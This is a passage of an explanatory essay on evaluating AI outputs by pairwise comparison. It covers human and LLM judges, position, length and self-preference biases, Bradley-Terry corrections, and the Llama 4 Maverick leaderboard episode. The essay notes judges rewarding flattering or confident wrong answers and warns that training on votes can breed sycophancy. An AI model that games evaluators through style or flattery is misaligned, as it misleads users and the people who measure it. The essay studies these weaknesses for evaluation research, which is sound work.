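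The choice of judges can matter as much. *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* (Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs, 2022) cites a study in which pupils and teachers compared work about a chemistry experiment. Each group produced a highly consistent ranking, but the pupils favoured factual recall and the teachers favoured scientific explanation. A panel can therefore be consistent without judging the quality the evaluator meant to measure. Anthropic selected its crowdworkers by how well they wrote, guessing that good writers would also be good judges, and about 20 people supplied most of the data. Its researchers agreed with the workers on only about 63% of a sample of the same pairs, where chance would give 50%.

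Jones and Davies suggest choosing judges to fit the research question, such as English teachers for the quality of writing and members of the public for the everyday meaning of words. By that rule, ordinary users are good judges of whether an assistant's reply was useful to them, but they need something to check against to judge whether its drug dosages are right.

Reference material can supply that. For AI outputs it might be a source document, the results of running the code, or, for critiques, a list of known bugs. But reference material also changes what judges do. In *How do judges in Comparative Judgement exercises make their judgements?*, Leech and Chambers (2022) watched ten examiners rank exam scripts while thinking aloud. The examiners had the mark scheme to refresh their memories but were told not to re-mark the scripts. Seven consulted it while judging. Three re-marked the scripts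 and added up the totals, and one of those three never compared the scripts with each other. Part of the data from this comparison exercise therefore came from rating. An evaluator who wants holistic comparisons has to train judges to make them, as Leech and Chambers recommend, or at least watch what they do.

### The argument over comparing in schools

Advocates of comparative judgment, as education researchers call the method, argue that it cancels out differences in severity, because a harsh marker and a lenient one can still agree on which of two essays is better. They say it also removes the need for a detailed scoring rubric, which can miss the point of an open-ended task. They also argue that people are better at comparing than at rating. Jones and Davies illustrate this with weight, since people's estimates of how heavy an object is vary, but they agree on which of two objects is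 heavier.

Alastair Pollitt, who brought pairwise comparison into English educational assessment, argued that nothing could be more valid than judging directly that one piece of work is more creative than another, and that no evidence of validity could be better than agreement among many judges. Kelly and colleagues call this the "intrinsic validity" argument and reject it. Its advocates rarely define who counts as an expert, and they value diverse views yet sometimes discard judges whose choices don't fit the majority. A school-leaver who misses a university place also can't get an explanation from a list of wins and losses, though Pollitt replied that an appeal could go to further judges.

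They also find the psychological case for comparison weaker than its advocates suggest. Thurstone's judges could take in two handwriting samples almost at a glance, but someone comparing long essays has to remember the first while reading the second, and may fall back on the internal standard that comparison was meant to replace. Advocates often quote the psychologist Donald Laming as saying that all judgments are comparisons, but he added that these comparisons are "little better than ordinal". He concluded that exams should stick to questions whose answers can be marked objectively.

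Kelly and colleagues had cited work by Ian Jones and Matthew Inglis as an example of the intrinsic validity argument. In *The validity of comparative judgement* (2023), Jones and Inglis agree that intrinsic validity would be a weak basis for reform and say that they never relied on it. They point instead to a decade of tests. Scores from comparisons correlated positively, and often highly, with marks from rubrics in maths and science. In secondary schools, pupils' numeracy predicted their comparison scores in maths, while their written communication did not. In primary schools both did, which suggests that judges can mistake good writing for good maths. Postgraduates who had not studied maths since age 16 judged mathematical work unreliably, so expertise did seem to matter.

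The high correlation with marks is a good answer to the charge that nobody had checked. It is weaker support for the claim that comparing is better than marking, because it shows that the two methods largely agree but not which is more accurate when they differ.

Gill (2022), in *The concurrent validity of Comparative Judgement outcomes compared with marks*, tested that directly on 20 sets of data from English school exams. For each pair of scripts, Gill took an examiner's judgement of which was better and the order given by their original marks, then checked which agreed more closely with the candidates' results on their other papers. Marks agreed more closely in 16 of the 20 sets. In one English language exam, for instance, the correlation was 0.66 for marks and 0.57 for comparisons.

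This result calls for some caution because several of the sets come from the same exam, and the yardstick consisted of marks, which could favour marking if comparisons reward different skills. An earlier study, which Gill co-wrote, found that examiners compared scripts better than they graded them, but those examiners graded without a mark scheme. The two results would be consistent if comparing works better than rating from memory but worse than rating against a detailed written standard. That seems the most likely explanation, although neither study varied the mark scheme to test it.

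According to Gill, comparative judgment works because it collects many quick opinions on each script, whereas a marked script usually gets one. Collecting those opinions can take longer than marking. In one of the studies that Kelly and colleagues review, a comparison took 33 seconds and marking a report took 51. At the common guideline of ten comparisons per script, each report would need five and a half minutes of judging time, enough to mark it six times.

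### Handwriting, spelling and blank answers

The ten examiners whom Leech and Chambers observed were taking part in an experiment reported in *Exploring the Validity of Comparative Judgement* (Chambers and Cunningham, 2022). The experiment tested whether features that earn no marks affect comparisons. The researchers took 40 scripts from a 2019 physical education exam, ten for each of four features. Volunteers copied out the scripts and produced versions with neater presentation, more legible handwriting, corrected spelling and grammar, or blanks in place of some wrong answers, which score zero either way. None of these changes should have changed the mark.

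Each examiner ranked 20 packs of four scripts and saw only one version of any script. The packs mixed the 2019 scripts with others from 2018. The examiners didn't know about the alterations. Chambers and Cunningham fitted a scale to the rankings and converted the differences between versions into approximate marks out of 60. The intervals below follow from the standard errors they report.

| Change to the script | Average shift in marks | 95% interval |
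|---|---|---|
| Neater presentation | +1.0 | −6.4 to +8.3 |
| More legible handwriting | +4.7 | −0.1 to +9.4 |
| Corrected spelling, punctuation and grammar | +1.3 | −2.3 to +4.8 |
| Blanks in place of wrong answers | −5.2 | −9.6 to −0.8 |

Blank answers clearly lowered a script's score. Handwriting probably affected scores too, though some of that effect may be legitimate, since an examiner who can't read an answer can't tell whether it is right. Chambers and Cunningham take the other two results as reassuring, but with only ten scripts per feature, the experiment could easily have missed a neatness effect of several marks.

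The most relevant result for AI is that examiners preferred a script that answered a question wrongly to one that left it blank. Similarly, Anthropic's preference models scored a wrong explanation above an admission of ignorance. If judges of AI systems share this tendency, an overall comparison will reward a model for guessing. An evaluator who cares about honesty would have to ask judges about it explicitly, or count false statements.

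### LLM judges: finer distinctions, relevant or not

LLM judges, too, are commonly thought to be better at comparing outputs than at scoring them one at a time. *Who can we trust?* (2026) describes comparisons as more stable and closer to human judgment. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) cites an early result in which ChatGPT-3.5 estimated the difficulty of 658 reading questions. Its comparisons correlated with the true difficulty at 0.404, while its ratings of individual questions correlated at 0.183.

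Much of the advantage of comparison over scoring comes from avoiding ties. LLM judges use rating scales coarsely, so they often give different answers the same score. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 could score answers from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and 67% of pairs tied. When asked to compare the answers instead, it nearly always picked one, and its choices recovered information that the scores had lost. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a pre-registered test with two judge models. The stronger model ranked descriptions of simulated landings more accurately than the weaker one but scored them less accurately, because its scores clustered at 0 and 9 and left half the pairs tied.

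In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) compared judging formats using three judge models and 15,406 answers. A 0–100 scale was equivalent to only seven to twelve equally used levels. With accept-or-reject verdicts, answers tied for the top score on more than three-quarters of prompts. Yet when they trained models on the answers that each format selected, they could not detect a difference between the formats, including pairwise comparison. The pairwise comparisons also agreed less well with reference scores from GPT-4 than the 0–100 ratings did, partly because the judges favoured whichever answer appeared in a particular position and the schedule of comparisons didn't balance positions.

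The same sensitivity to small differences can do harm when the differences are irrelevant. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested four open-weight judge models on pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks. After each judge had picked a preferred answer, another model rewrote the losing one to sound more assertive, more long-winded or more flattering, with instructions to leave the facts and any errors unchanged. When the judges evaluated the pairs again, their preference flipped in about 35% of cases when they compared the answers directly and 9% when they gave each answer an absolute score. The gap was similar for all three kinds of rewriting. Across individual judges and rewrites, flips ranged from 25.5% to 42.5% for comparisons and from 7% to 12% for scores.

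A low flip rate does not prove good judgment, because a judge that gave every answer the same score would never flip. Tripathi and colleagues ran two further experiments that help address this concern. In the first, both answers followed a set of formatting instructions perfectly, so a tie was the right verdict. The judges gave equal scores in 85–93% of cases but called a tie in only 2–7% of comparisons. In the second, one answer broke one, two or all three of its instructions. At first, the judges could identify the better answer in both formats. When the worse answer became more assertive, comparisons became much less accurate, especially if that answer broke only one or two instructions, while scores stayed as accurate as before. So scoring was not simply insensitive to differences in quality, at least for faults this easy to check.

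It is unclear how far the 35% figure applies to other judges, because the models tested were small and mid-sized ones from 2024 that gave verdicts without reasoning first. The quality of the MT-Bench answers was also not independently verified, so a few of the flips may have been reasonable responses to a clearer answer. The direction of the result is easier to believe than its size. Pairwise comparison magnifies whatever differs between two answers, which helps when they differ in quality but hurts when they differ mainly in tone.

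### Better order, or scores in a better place?

Some of the apparent advantage of comparing disappears when evaluators examine how judgments are turned into scores. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, Huang and Zhou (2026) had GPT-4o-mini assess 232 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, from their titles and abstracts. The model rated each paper from 1 to 10 in one condition and compared papers in pairs in another. Huang and Zhou computed Elo ratings from the comparisons and rescaled them to run from 1 to 10. The two methods ordered the papers about equally well. Their rank correlations with human reviewers' scores were 0.422 for rating and 0.410 for comparing, a difference well within the margin of error.

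Direct ratings and Elo scores gave very different results when used to accept or reject papers. With a cut-off of 6, direct ratings flagged only 4.3% of the papers that human reviewers had scored below 6, while Elo scores flagged 66.4%. The model had put 97% of its direct ratings between 6 and 8, so almost every paper passed. The Elo scores were more spread out, partly because the researchers had stretched them.

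Huang and Zhou then ran both methods on all 11,513 scored submissions and set each method's cut-off so that it rejected 59.5% of papers, the same share as the human scores. This changed the cut-off but not the order of the papers. Rating now agreed with the human decisions more than Elo did, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.112 against 0.079, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Rating also needed about a quarter as many calls to the model. On the smaller sample, averaging five ratings per paper, which took as much computation as the comparisons, raised the rank correlation to 0.482.

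Comparing therefore improved where the scores fell, but not the order in which they ranked the papers. Neither method was good enough to use, since rejecting every paper would have been more accurate. The result also depends on the judge model. With two other models, a different method did best each time. The correction also requires knowing what share of papers deserves rejection, which an evaluator in practice would have to estimate from cases of known quality.

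### Matching the format to the evaluation

Pairwise comparison makes most sense when the evaluator needs a ranking and has no good written standard. A typical case is choosing between two versions of an assistant that both give acceptable advice. The differences are likely to be small, and many would be recorded as ties on a rating scale, but users can say which reply served them better. When two properties might conflict, the evaluator should ask about each one separately. The answers should also be matched for length and tone as far as possible.

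Rating is the natural choice when a decision depends on a threshold, such as a hospital's limit on how often an assistant may give dangerous advice. Jones and Davies think comparison is unlikely to help with work that can be scored objectively, such as spelling tests. It is also unlikely to help with faults that can be checked, such as false citations.

Evaluators can also use both formats together, as with the clinicians, whose ratings showed how many of their preferences had nothing to do with safety. With an LLM judge, it is easy to try both formats before choosing one. A few hundred pairs whose correct order is known would be enough, provided the worse answer is the more confident one in some of them.

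## Detecting and correcting the judge's biases

A judge may favour whichever answer comes first, and it may also favour the longer one. These biases need different remedies. An evaluator can reverse the order without changing either output, so the effect of order cancels on average if each system comes first half the time. Reversing the order doesn't cancel the effects of length, style, flattery or traces of authorship, because these are features of the outputs themselves. A system that writes long answers writes them in both positions and against every opponent, so a judge that consistently favours length gives it extra wins throughout. The Bradley-Terry model treats those wins like any others and gives the system a higher latent score. Collecting more votes reduces the random error in that score but not the bias.

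### Cancelling the effect of position

To measure a position effect, an analyst can add an order term, γ, to the Bradley-Terry formula:

log-odds that the first output wins = θ_first − θ_second + γ

A positive γ means that the judge favours the first output, and a negative γ that it favours the second. Take a judge that prefers A to B in 75% of comparisons when A comes first and in 45% when A comes second. In log-odds these are 1.10 and −0.20. The order term helps A in the first case and hurts it in the second, so

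θ_A − θ_B + γ = 1.10
θ_A − θ_B − γ = −0.20

Half the sum of the equations gives a score difference of 0.45, and half their difference gives γ = 0.65. Without the order term, A would win about 61% of comparisons. Between two equally good outputs, this judge would pick the first about 66% of the time.

Averaging the win rates from the two orders gives 60%, which is close enough. The two methods differ more when the order term is large. With the same score difference and a γ of 2.35, A would win 94% of comparisons when it came first and 13% when it came second, an average of just under 54%. A still comes out ahead, but position decides so many comparisons that its lead appears to be 25 Elo points instead of 78. The formula recovers the full lead, as long as the order term is the same for every pair.

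Evaluators can either randomize the order of the two answers for each comparison or run every pair in both orders. Random order needs half as many judgments and works for a ranking based on many prompts. Running both orders also shows which verdicts depend on position. Some evaluators then count a win only when the judge prefers the same answer both times, as *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) does when comparing systems that look up documents before answering.

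Keeping only the verdicts that survive a change of order can distort the win rate. Suppose the judge above compares 100 pairs in both orders and is consistent except for its bias toward the first position. A wins 45 pairs in both orders, B wins 25, and the other 30 go to whichever output comes first. Counting those 30 as ties gives A a win rate of 60%, the same as averaging over both orders. Dropping them gives 45 out of 70, or 64%. If the judge is also noisy, so that each verdict independently has a 75% chance of going to A when A comes first and a 45% chance when A comes second, then A wins both times in about 34 pairs and B in about 14. A's share of the surviving verdicts rises to 71%, although neither the outputs nor the average has changed. A win rate based only on surviving verdicts therefore depends partly on how noisy the judge is, which makes it a poor basis for comparing results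 from different judges.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Judges Matters* that treating reversals as ties cancels the effect of position but also discards any real preference the judge had on those pairs. The loss mostly affects fine distinctions, because reversals are concentrated on close pairs, as Brocai and Becker (2026) found in *Pair Difficulty Matters*.

### How much order matters to current judges

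In the broadest recent check, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judge models in March and April 2026 with their built-in reasoning switched off. It swapped the order of answers from MT-Bench, and for 16 of the judges it also reported reversals on JudgeBench, whose harder items have objectively correct answers. Three other studies used more specialised material. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared news summaries of matched length, *LLMAdBench* (2026) used chatbot answers that contain advertising, and *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) used long texts.

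| Study | Material | Verdicts that changed with the order |
|---|---|---|
| Norman and colleagues | MT-Bench conversations | 9% (median of 16 judges) |
| Norman and colleagues | JudgeBench problems | 17% (median of 16 judges) |
| Zarei and colleagues | News summaries, no ties allowed | 24–53% (four judges) |
| *LLMAdBench* | Answers with advertising | 31% (mean of eight judges) |
| Awuni and colleagues | Mixed prompts | 55% (four open-weight judges together) |
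| *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* | One set of long texts | 79% (GPT-4o-mini) |

The studies treat ties differently, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Still, the material being judged seems to matter at least as much as the judge. GPT-4o-mini, an older model that researchers still often use, changed its verdict on 13% of MT-Bench pairs, 38% of JudgeBench pairs and 79% of the long texts.

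Some reversals are noise and would occur even if the judge repeated a comparison without swapping the outputs. Awuni and colleagues give a rule for telling when noise cannot explain all of them. If a judge ignores order and picks A with probability p each time, two verdicts disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. Their panel's reversal rate of 55% exceeds that limit, and one of its members, Google's Gemma 2, reached 79%.

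Noise tends to push verdicts toward both positions equally, so evaluators also measure the net preference for one position. Norman and colleagues calculated how far the first position's share of wins was from 50%. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, but 8.3 for GPT-5.4, one of the newest models in the test, and 19.2 for the small Qwen 3 8B. A newer or more capable judge can therefore still have a position effect.

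Repeating comparisons with the answers in the same order does not reveal position bias, because a judge that always picked the first answer would have a perfect test-retest reliability of 1. Qwen 3 8B's reliability of 0.992 therefore shows only that it almost always gave the same verdict when the researchers repeated a comparison.

A small order effect on one task also does not carry over to another. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a net order effect of only 4.1 points on MT-Bench. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested it on SummEval, a collection of news summaries, and found 908 comparisons in which its answers changed with the order. In 794 of them it chose whichever summary came second in both orders, and in only one did it choose whichever came first. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the same summaries, the corresponding counts were 68 and 38 out of 142.

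The layout of the prompt can reverse the order effect. Zarei and colleagues showed the judge a news article either before or after two summaries of it. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. DeepSeek-V3.1 leaned toward the second summary when the article came last and very strongly toward the first when the article came first. An order term estimated with one prompt template may therefore have the wrong sign for another.

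Zarei and colleagues also tried to make the judges less dependent on order by letting them answer "Equal" and having them compare the summaries criterion by criterion before giving an overall verdict. Together, these changes reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44–65%. Part of the reduction comes from judges calling a tie in both orders, which is consistent but doesn't show which summary is better.

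### Adjusting for length and formatting

Swapping does nothing about a taste for length, because the longer answer is still longer in second place. Analysts can instead estimate the taste and subtract it. They add a length term to the Bradley-Terry model:

log-odds that A beats B = θ_A − θ_B + β × (length of A's answer − length of B's answer)

Suppose A wins 60% of its comparisons with B, a log-odds of 0.405, and its answers are typically 100 words longer. If the fitted β is 0.004 per word, length accounts for 0.40 of that 0.405. The difference in scores accounts for the remaining 0.005, so A's predicted win rate at equal length is about 50%.

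The estimate of β comes from variation in the length gap across prompts. In this example, A would win about half the comparisons in which the two answers were equally long, 60% when its answer was 100 words longer, and 69% when it was 200 words longer. If A's answers were always 100 words longer than B's, the analyst could not separate the effect of length from that of merit using votes on this pair. The analyst would have to estimate β from other pairs of models and assume that judges give length the same weight when comparing A and B.

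The length-controlled version of AlpacaEval takes the same approach. It fits a regression to the judge's preferences, with terms for the candidate model, the instruction and the difference in length between the outputs, then predicts what the win rate would be if the outputs were equally long.

Arena makes a similar adjustment, called style control, to human votes. In *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS, which then ran the site, asked why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and why Claude ranked lower than people's experience with it suggested. The ranking changed when LMSYS controlled for length and markdown formatting (headings, bold type and lists). LMSYS took this as evidence that style strongly affects a model's position.

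An evaluator can also equalise length before judging. Zarei and colleagues had four models summarise 200 science articles from the *Guardian*, and four judge models compared the results. In the first drafts, the longer summary won 74% of decided comparisons, though it was only 13 or 14 words longer on average than the one it beat. The researchers then set a target of 10% of the article's word count and sent drafts back for revision until nearly all were close to it. The longer summary's win rate fell to 57%.

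By then the typical difference in length was about one word, which can hardly sway a judge by itself. The remaining advantage may come from something correlated with length, such as an extra fact that uses up the allowance. If so, some of the original 74% probably reflected a preference for content too.

Norman and colleagues found almost no preference for longer answers in the same period. Across their 21 judges, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict never exceeded 0.011, compared with about 0.25 for the uncontrolled summaries. They caution that this result comes from one set of instructions to the judge. A correlation also can't separate a preference for length from a preference for quality. If the longer answers in a dataset are often worse, a judge that favors length but also penalizes errors could show no correlation.

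### When the adjustment removes real merit

An answer may be longer because it covers a drug's side effects as well as its dose. If people prefer it for that reason, subtracting the effect of length removes part of what made the answer better. Similarly, a numbered list makes instructions clearer and easier to follow, but style control counts the list as style and subtracts its effect too.

The regression shows only that longer answers won more often, so it cannot separate how much of β comes from the judge's taste for length and how much from longer answers being better. For example, the clinicians in Elhassan and colleagues' study tended to prefer complete answers, which were probably also longer.

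*Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) gives an example of a stylistic cue that carries real information. The study used questions with known answers and compared pairs in which both answers were right or both were wrong, so the judge could not choose on correctness. The judges often penalised "echo", which is when a model keeps repeating itself after its final answer. Echo is a fault of style, but answers with more of it also tended to be wrong (its correlation with accuracy was about −0.5). Judges that penalise echo will therefore often favour the more accurate model, but for a superficial reason.

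Remeli and Hardt also added terms for length, headings, bold text and lists to a Bradley-Terry fit. This barely changed how well the ranking matched the models' accuracy, even though about 58% of the comparisons were between answers that were both right or both wrong, which should have given style many chances to distort the ranking. The likely reason is that style either varies little among ordinary models or correlates with their ability. This result applies to questions with a checkable answer, and they did not test models trained specifically to win comparisons.

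Reporting both figures makes sense. In the example above, A's 60% is the better estimate of how often people will prefer its answers as it writes them. The 50% estimates how often they would prefer A's answers if both models wrote answers of equal length. A developer choosing an assistant for users may care more about the 60%. A researcher who wants to know whether A has better judgment should look at the 50%, then check by hand whether A's extra words contain anything useful.

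### Llama 4 Maverick and the taste of voters

In April 2025 Meta released the open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick. In the launch announcement, Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena's leaderboard. On 8 April LMArena said that the version Meta had entered was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer (Willison, 2025).

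Meta had disclosed that the model was experimental. The site listed it as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", and the announcement attributed the score to "an experimental chat version". But as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted, Meta did not tell readers that the result didn't apply to the model they could download. The rules did not specifically forbid testing customised versions.

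LMArena released more than 2,000 of the variant's comparisons, including the prompts, answers and votes. The variant's answers were longer and more heavily formatted, and they often used emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena also added the downloadable version to the leaderboard, where it ranked below rivals that were already months old, Neowin reported.

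Visitors did prefer the experimental model's answers, so its score was a valid measure of their preferences. It was not a valid measure of the released model or of general ability. It is unclear how much of the gap between the two versions came from style alone, because they may also have differed in substance.

Style control would have removed some of the advantage from length and formatting, but it had no term for emojis or a cheerful tone. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extends the method with a count of emojis and five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive. LMArena acknowledges that the analysis is observational and that positive answers might also be better.

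Such corrections cover only the features that analysts have thought to measure. Training a model on votes strengthens whatever features win votes, including ones the developer hasn't identified. These could include agreeing with users when they are wrong, known as sycophancy. Training on votes also makes Remeli and Hardt's result less reassuring, because a stylistic cue that correlates with accuracy among ordinary models can stop doing so once a developer optimises for it.

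### Does a judge prefer its own work?

When an LLM judge picks its own answer over another model's, it may be biased, or its answer may be better. The raw rate at which a model votes for itself can't distinguish the two, because a strong model would have a high rate even if it judged fairly. Researchers have tried several ways to separate bias from quality.

*Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the score a judge gives its own answers with a "gold" judgment of the same answers, which stands in for their true quality, and counts any excess as self-preference. This avoids counting a judge as biased just because its answers are good. But a judge that got a question wrong will probably also have trouble judging answers to that question, so it may choose its own wrong answer by mistake rather than out of self-preference.

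Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested for self-preference by changing who wrote the answer. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's and measured how often the judge voted for its own. Then they replaced that answer with an equally wrong or inferior one from a third model and measured again. They counted only the difference between the two rates as self-preference. On reading questions, for example, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers 35.3% of its vote, only 6.5 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers.

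Across 16 models and nine datasets, the judges' uncertainty explained 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had found. On AlpacaEval's open-ended instructions, the three smallest Qwen 2.5 models showed no self-preference beyond what uncertainty explained, but in the larger ones the remainder grew with size, from 4.9 points at 7 billion parameters to 11.9 at 32 billion. If that pattern extends to bigger models, the average could understate the remaining bias in the judges people actually use.

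In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked for pairs of answers of equal quality instead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 other models' answers to 100 tasks, and the researchers kept pairs whose scores differed by at most a quarter of a point out of ten. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models, in both orders. Its self-preference was the rate at which it chose its own answer both times, minus the rate at which it consistently chose one particular answer when both came from other models.

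No single correction for self-preference would suit every judge, because eight of the 20 models significantly favoured their own answers and nine significantly favoured other models' answers. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer both times in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, which gives a self-preference of 30.7 points. DeepSeek-V3.2's self-preference was 22.6 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was −22.9, meaning it favoured other models' answers.

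These figures depend on the two scoring models' judgments of equal quality, and their scores correlated at only 0.66. The baseline mainly adjusts for how often a judge gives a firm verdict. It doesn't remove a preference for answers that resemble the judge's own. A model that favours detailed answers and also writes them would appear to prefer its own outputs, even if it could not recognise them.

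Awuni and colleagues studied a wider form of the problem, in which a judge favours models from its own family, such as one Qwen model judging another. They used four families of open-weight models, and no judge compared its own outputs. They measured the bias by comparing the support that one family's answers received from different judges. Comparing one judge's support for different families would make a judge from a strong family look biased just because that family's answers were better.

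| Family whose answers are judged | Win rate with its own family's judge | Average win rate with the other three judges | Lift (points) | Apparent bias by the obvious method (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 | 16.0 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 | 5.7 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 | −0.4 |

Qwen and Yi judges favored answers from their own model families equally. The obvious method of measuring this bias makes Qwen judges look heavily biased and Yi judges unbiased, only because Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest.

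The average lift of 6.7 points is larger than eight of the nine gaps between adjacent models in a top ten from length-controlled AlpacaEval, where the median gap was 1.09 points. This comparison of sizes does not show that AlpacaEval's own ranking is wrong. The four families also date from 2024.

Judges may prefer text from their own model family more because it is familiar than because of which model wrote it. They found this text easier to predict, giving each token (a word or piece of a word) about twice the probability they gave in text from other families. When Awuni and colleagues added this difference in predictability to their statistical model, the family effect fell by 61%. This correlation doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, but it suggests that hiding which model wrote each output would not be enough to remove it.

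Newer judges can also react to a name or label when there is no familiar text. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each chose 20 ingredients for a story from a shared list of 200, then rated each other's selections from 1 to 7. The wording of every ingredient was fixed, so the selections couldn't reveal any model's writing style.

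Without labels, seven of the ten judges rated their own selections higher on average. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated its selections highly. The researchers found no general self-preference after controlling for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges, and excluding two judges that hardly varied their ratings.

They then told the judges that a selection was "your own" or came from "another language model", sometimes falsely. Selections labelled as the judge's own scored about 0.4 points higher than those with the other label, regardless of who had made them. These were absolute ratings, so the size of the effect in pairwise comparison is unknown. The label is part of the presentation, so the evaluator can leave it out.

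A bias towards familiar style is harder to remove. One safe design is to compare outputs from the same underlying model. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* did this by having GPT-5.1 write both answers using different retrieval methods. The judge was also GPT-5.1, so authorship gave neither answer an advantage. A leaderboard of different models can't use this design. It can use judges from several families, but the choice of panel then affects the results. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, 18.5% of pairwise outcomes differed from those of a panel that balanced the families.

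### Biases that judges share

A panel of judges from different model families can offset each family's preference for its own models, but not a bias that all the judges share. All four judges that Zarei and colleagues tested favoured the longer summary, both before and after the adjustment. Adding a fifth judge with the same bias would raise confidence in the result without correcting it.

Judges that share a bias can agree quite often. If two judges each pick the longer answer in 80% of pairs, independently of each other, they will agree on 68% of pairs. That is more than the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers. Correcting for chance doesn't reveal the problem, because the shared preference for length makes the judges agree more often than chance predicts.

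Agreement with people is a better test only if the people don't share the judge's bias. For example, length-controlled AlpacaEval has a 0.98 correlation with Chatbot Arena, but Arena's own analysis later found that style influenced its votes. The correction therefore brought an automatic judge closer to voters who were themselves influenced by style.

A controlled edit can reveal a shared bias because it doesn't rely on anyone else's verdict. The experimenter changes one feature of an answer, leaves the content alone, and checks whether the judge's choice changes. Swapping the order of two answers is the simplest case. Tripathi and colleagues instead rewrote losing answers in a different style.

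Remeli and Hardt edited answers to test whether echo itself influenced the judge or merely accompanied other faults. They had OpenAI's o3 compare 500 pairs of answers to reasoning problems. In pairs where both answers were right or both were wrong, o3 chose answer A 65% of the time. When the researchers repeated the question and answer three times at the end of A, o3 chose A 29% of the time. When they did the same to B, it chose A 81% of the time. The added text contained nothing new, so the repetition must have caused the change.

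Where one answer was right and the other wrong, the edit had no clear effect. The estimated difference between adding echo to A and adding it to B was 7 points, with a 95% interval that included zero, compared with 52 points in the other pairs. So o3 relied on this cue mainly when the answers did not differ in correctness. An evaluator should therefore run edit tests on the kinds of pairs the leaderboard will contain, because a bias that decides close pairs may not show up in easy ones.

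A model that rewrites an answer to make it longer may also make it clearer or introduce an error, so someone has to check that the content is unchanged. The experimenter also needs to repeat some comparisons without an edit. If a judge changes 10% of its verdicts when the same comparisons are repeated, and 35% after an edit, the 35% figure overstates the edit's effect.

Blind expert checks can test whether the preferred output was actually better. Awuni and colleagues had researchers label 400 pairs without knowing which model had written which answer. The two annotators whose labels they kept agreed on 266 pairs. Adding these human verdicts to the analysis did not reduce the family effect, which is evidence that judges were not simply recognising better work from their own families. But the annotators disagreed often enough that smaller differences in quality could have gone unnoticed.

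Hiding who wrote each answer removes one source of bias, but it doesn't remove the experts' preference for longer or more confident answers. The examiners who preferred wrong answers to blank ones were also experts. To check honesty, for example, experts would need time and sources to verify each claim, and the sample would need enough pairs in which the longer or more confident answer is false.

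## Testing whether one ranking fits: cycles and disagreement among judges

Correcting a judge's biases doesn't guarantee that its choices fit on one scale. The Bradley-Terry model gives each system a latent score and predicts that the higher-scoring system will win more than half the time. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A must score higher than B and B higher than C, so the model must predict that A usually beats C. This property is called transitivity. If judges usually prefer C to A, no set of scores can reproduce all three results, but fitting the model still produces a score for every system.

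Because judges are noisy, researchers define transitivity in terms of probabilities. Suppose A beats B at least half the time, and B beats C at least half the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that A also beats C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires that A beats C at least as often as the higher of the other two win rates. In the earlier example, A beat B in 70% of comparisons and B beat C in 60%. A must then beat C at least 50% of the time under the weak condition and at least 70% under the strong one, while the Bradley-Terry model predicts a single value, 77.8%. If A actually beat C in 65%, an evaluator could still rank the systems A, B, C, but the gaps between their Bradley-Terry scores would not match all three win rates.

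Under strong stochastic transitivity, the better of two systems does at least as well as the other against every third system. A benchmark that compares each model with one baseline would then rank the models in the same order whichever baseline it used, apart from sampling error. If only weak stochastic transitivity holds, the order can depend on the baseline.

### Counting circular triads

In 1940 the statisticians M. G. Kendall and B. Babington Smith published a way to measure a judge's consistency without fitting a model. The judge compares every pair once, with no ties, and the analyst counts circular triads, which are sets of three items where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

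Suppose a judge compares five systems, A to E. Nine of the ten verdicts follow alphabetical order, but the judge prefers E to A. A and B each have three wins, C has two, and D and E have one each. In a triad without a cycle, one system beats both of the others, and a system with s wins does this in s(s − 1)/2 triads. The number of circular triads is therefore the total number of triads minus the sum of these terms:

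T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ s(s − 1)/2 = 10 − (3 + 3 + 1 + 0 + 0) = 3

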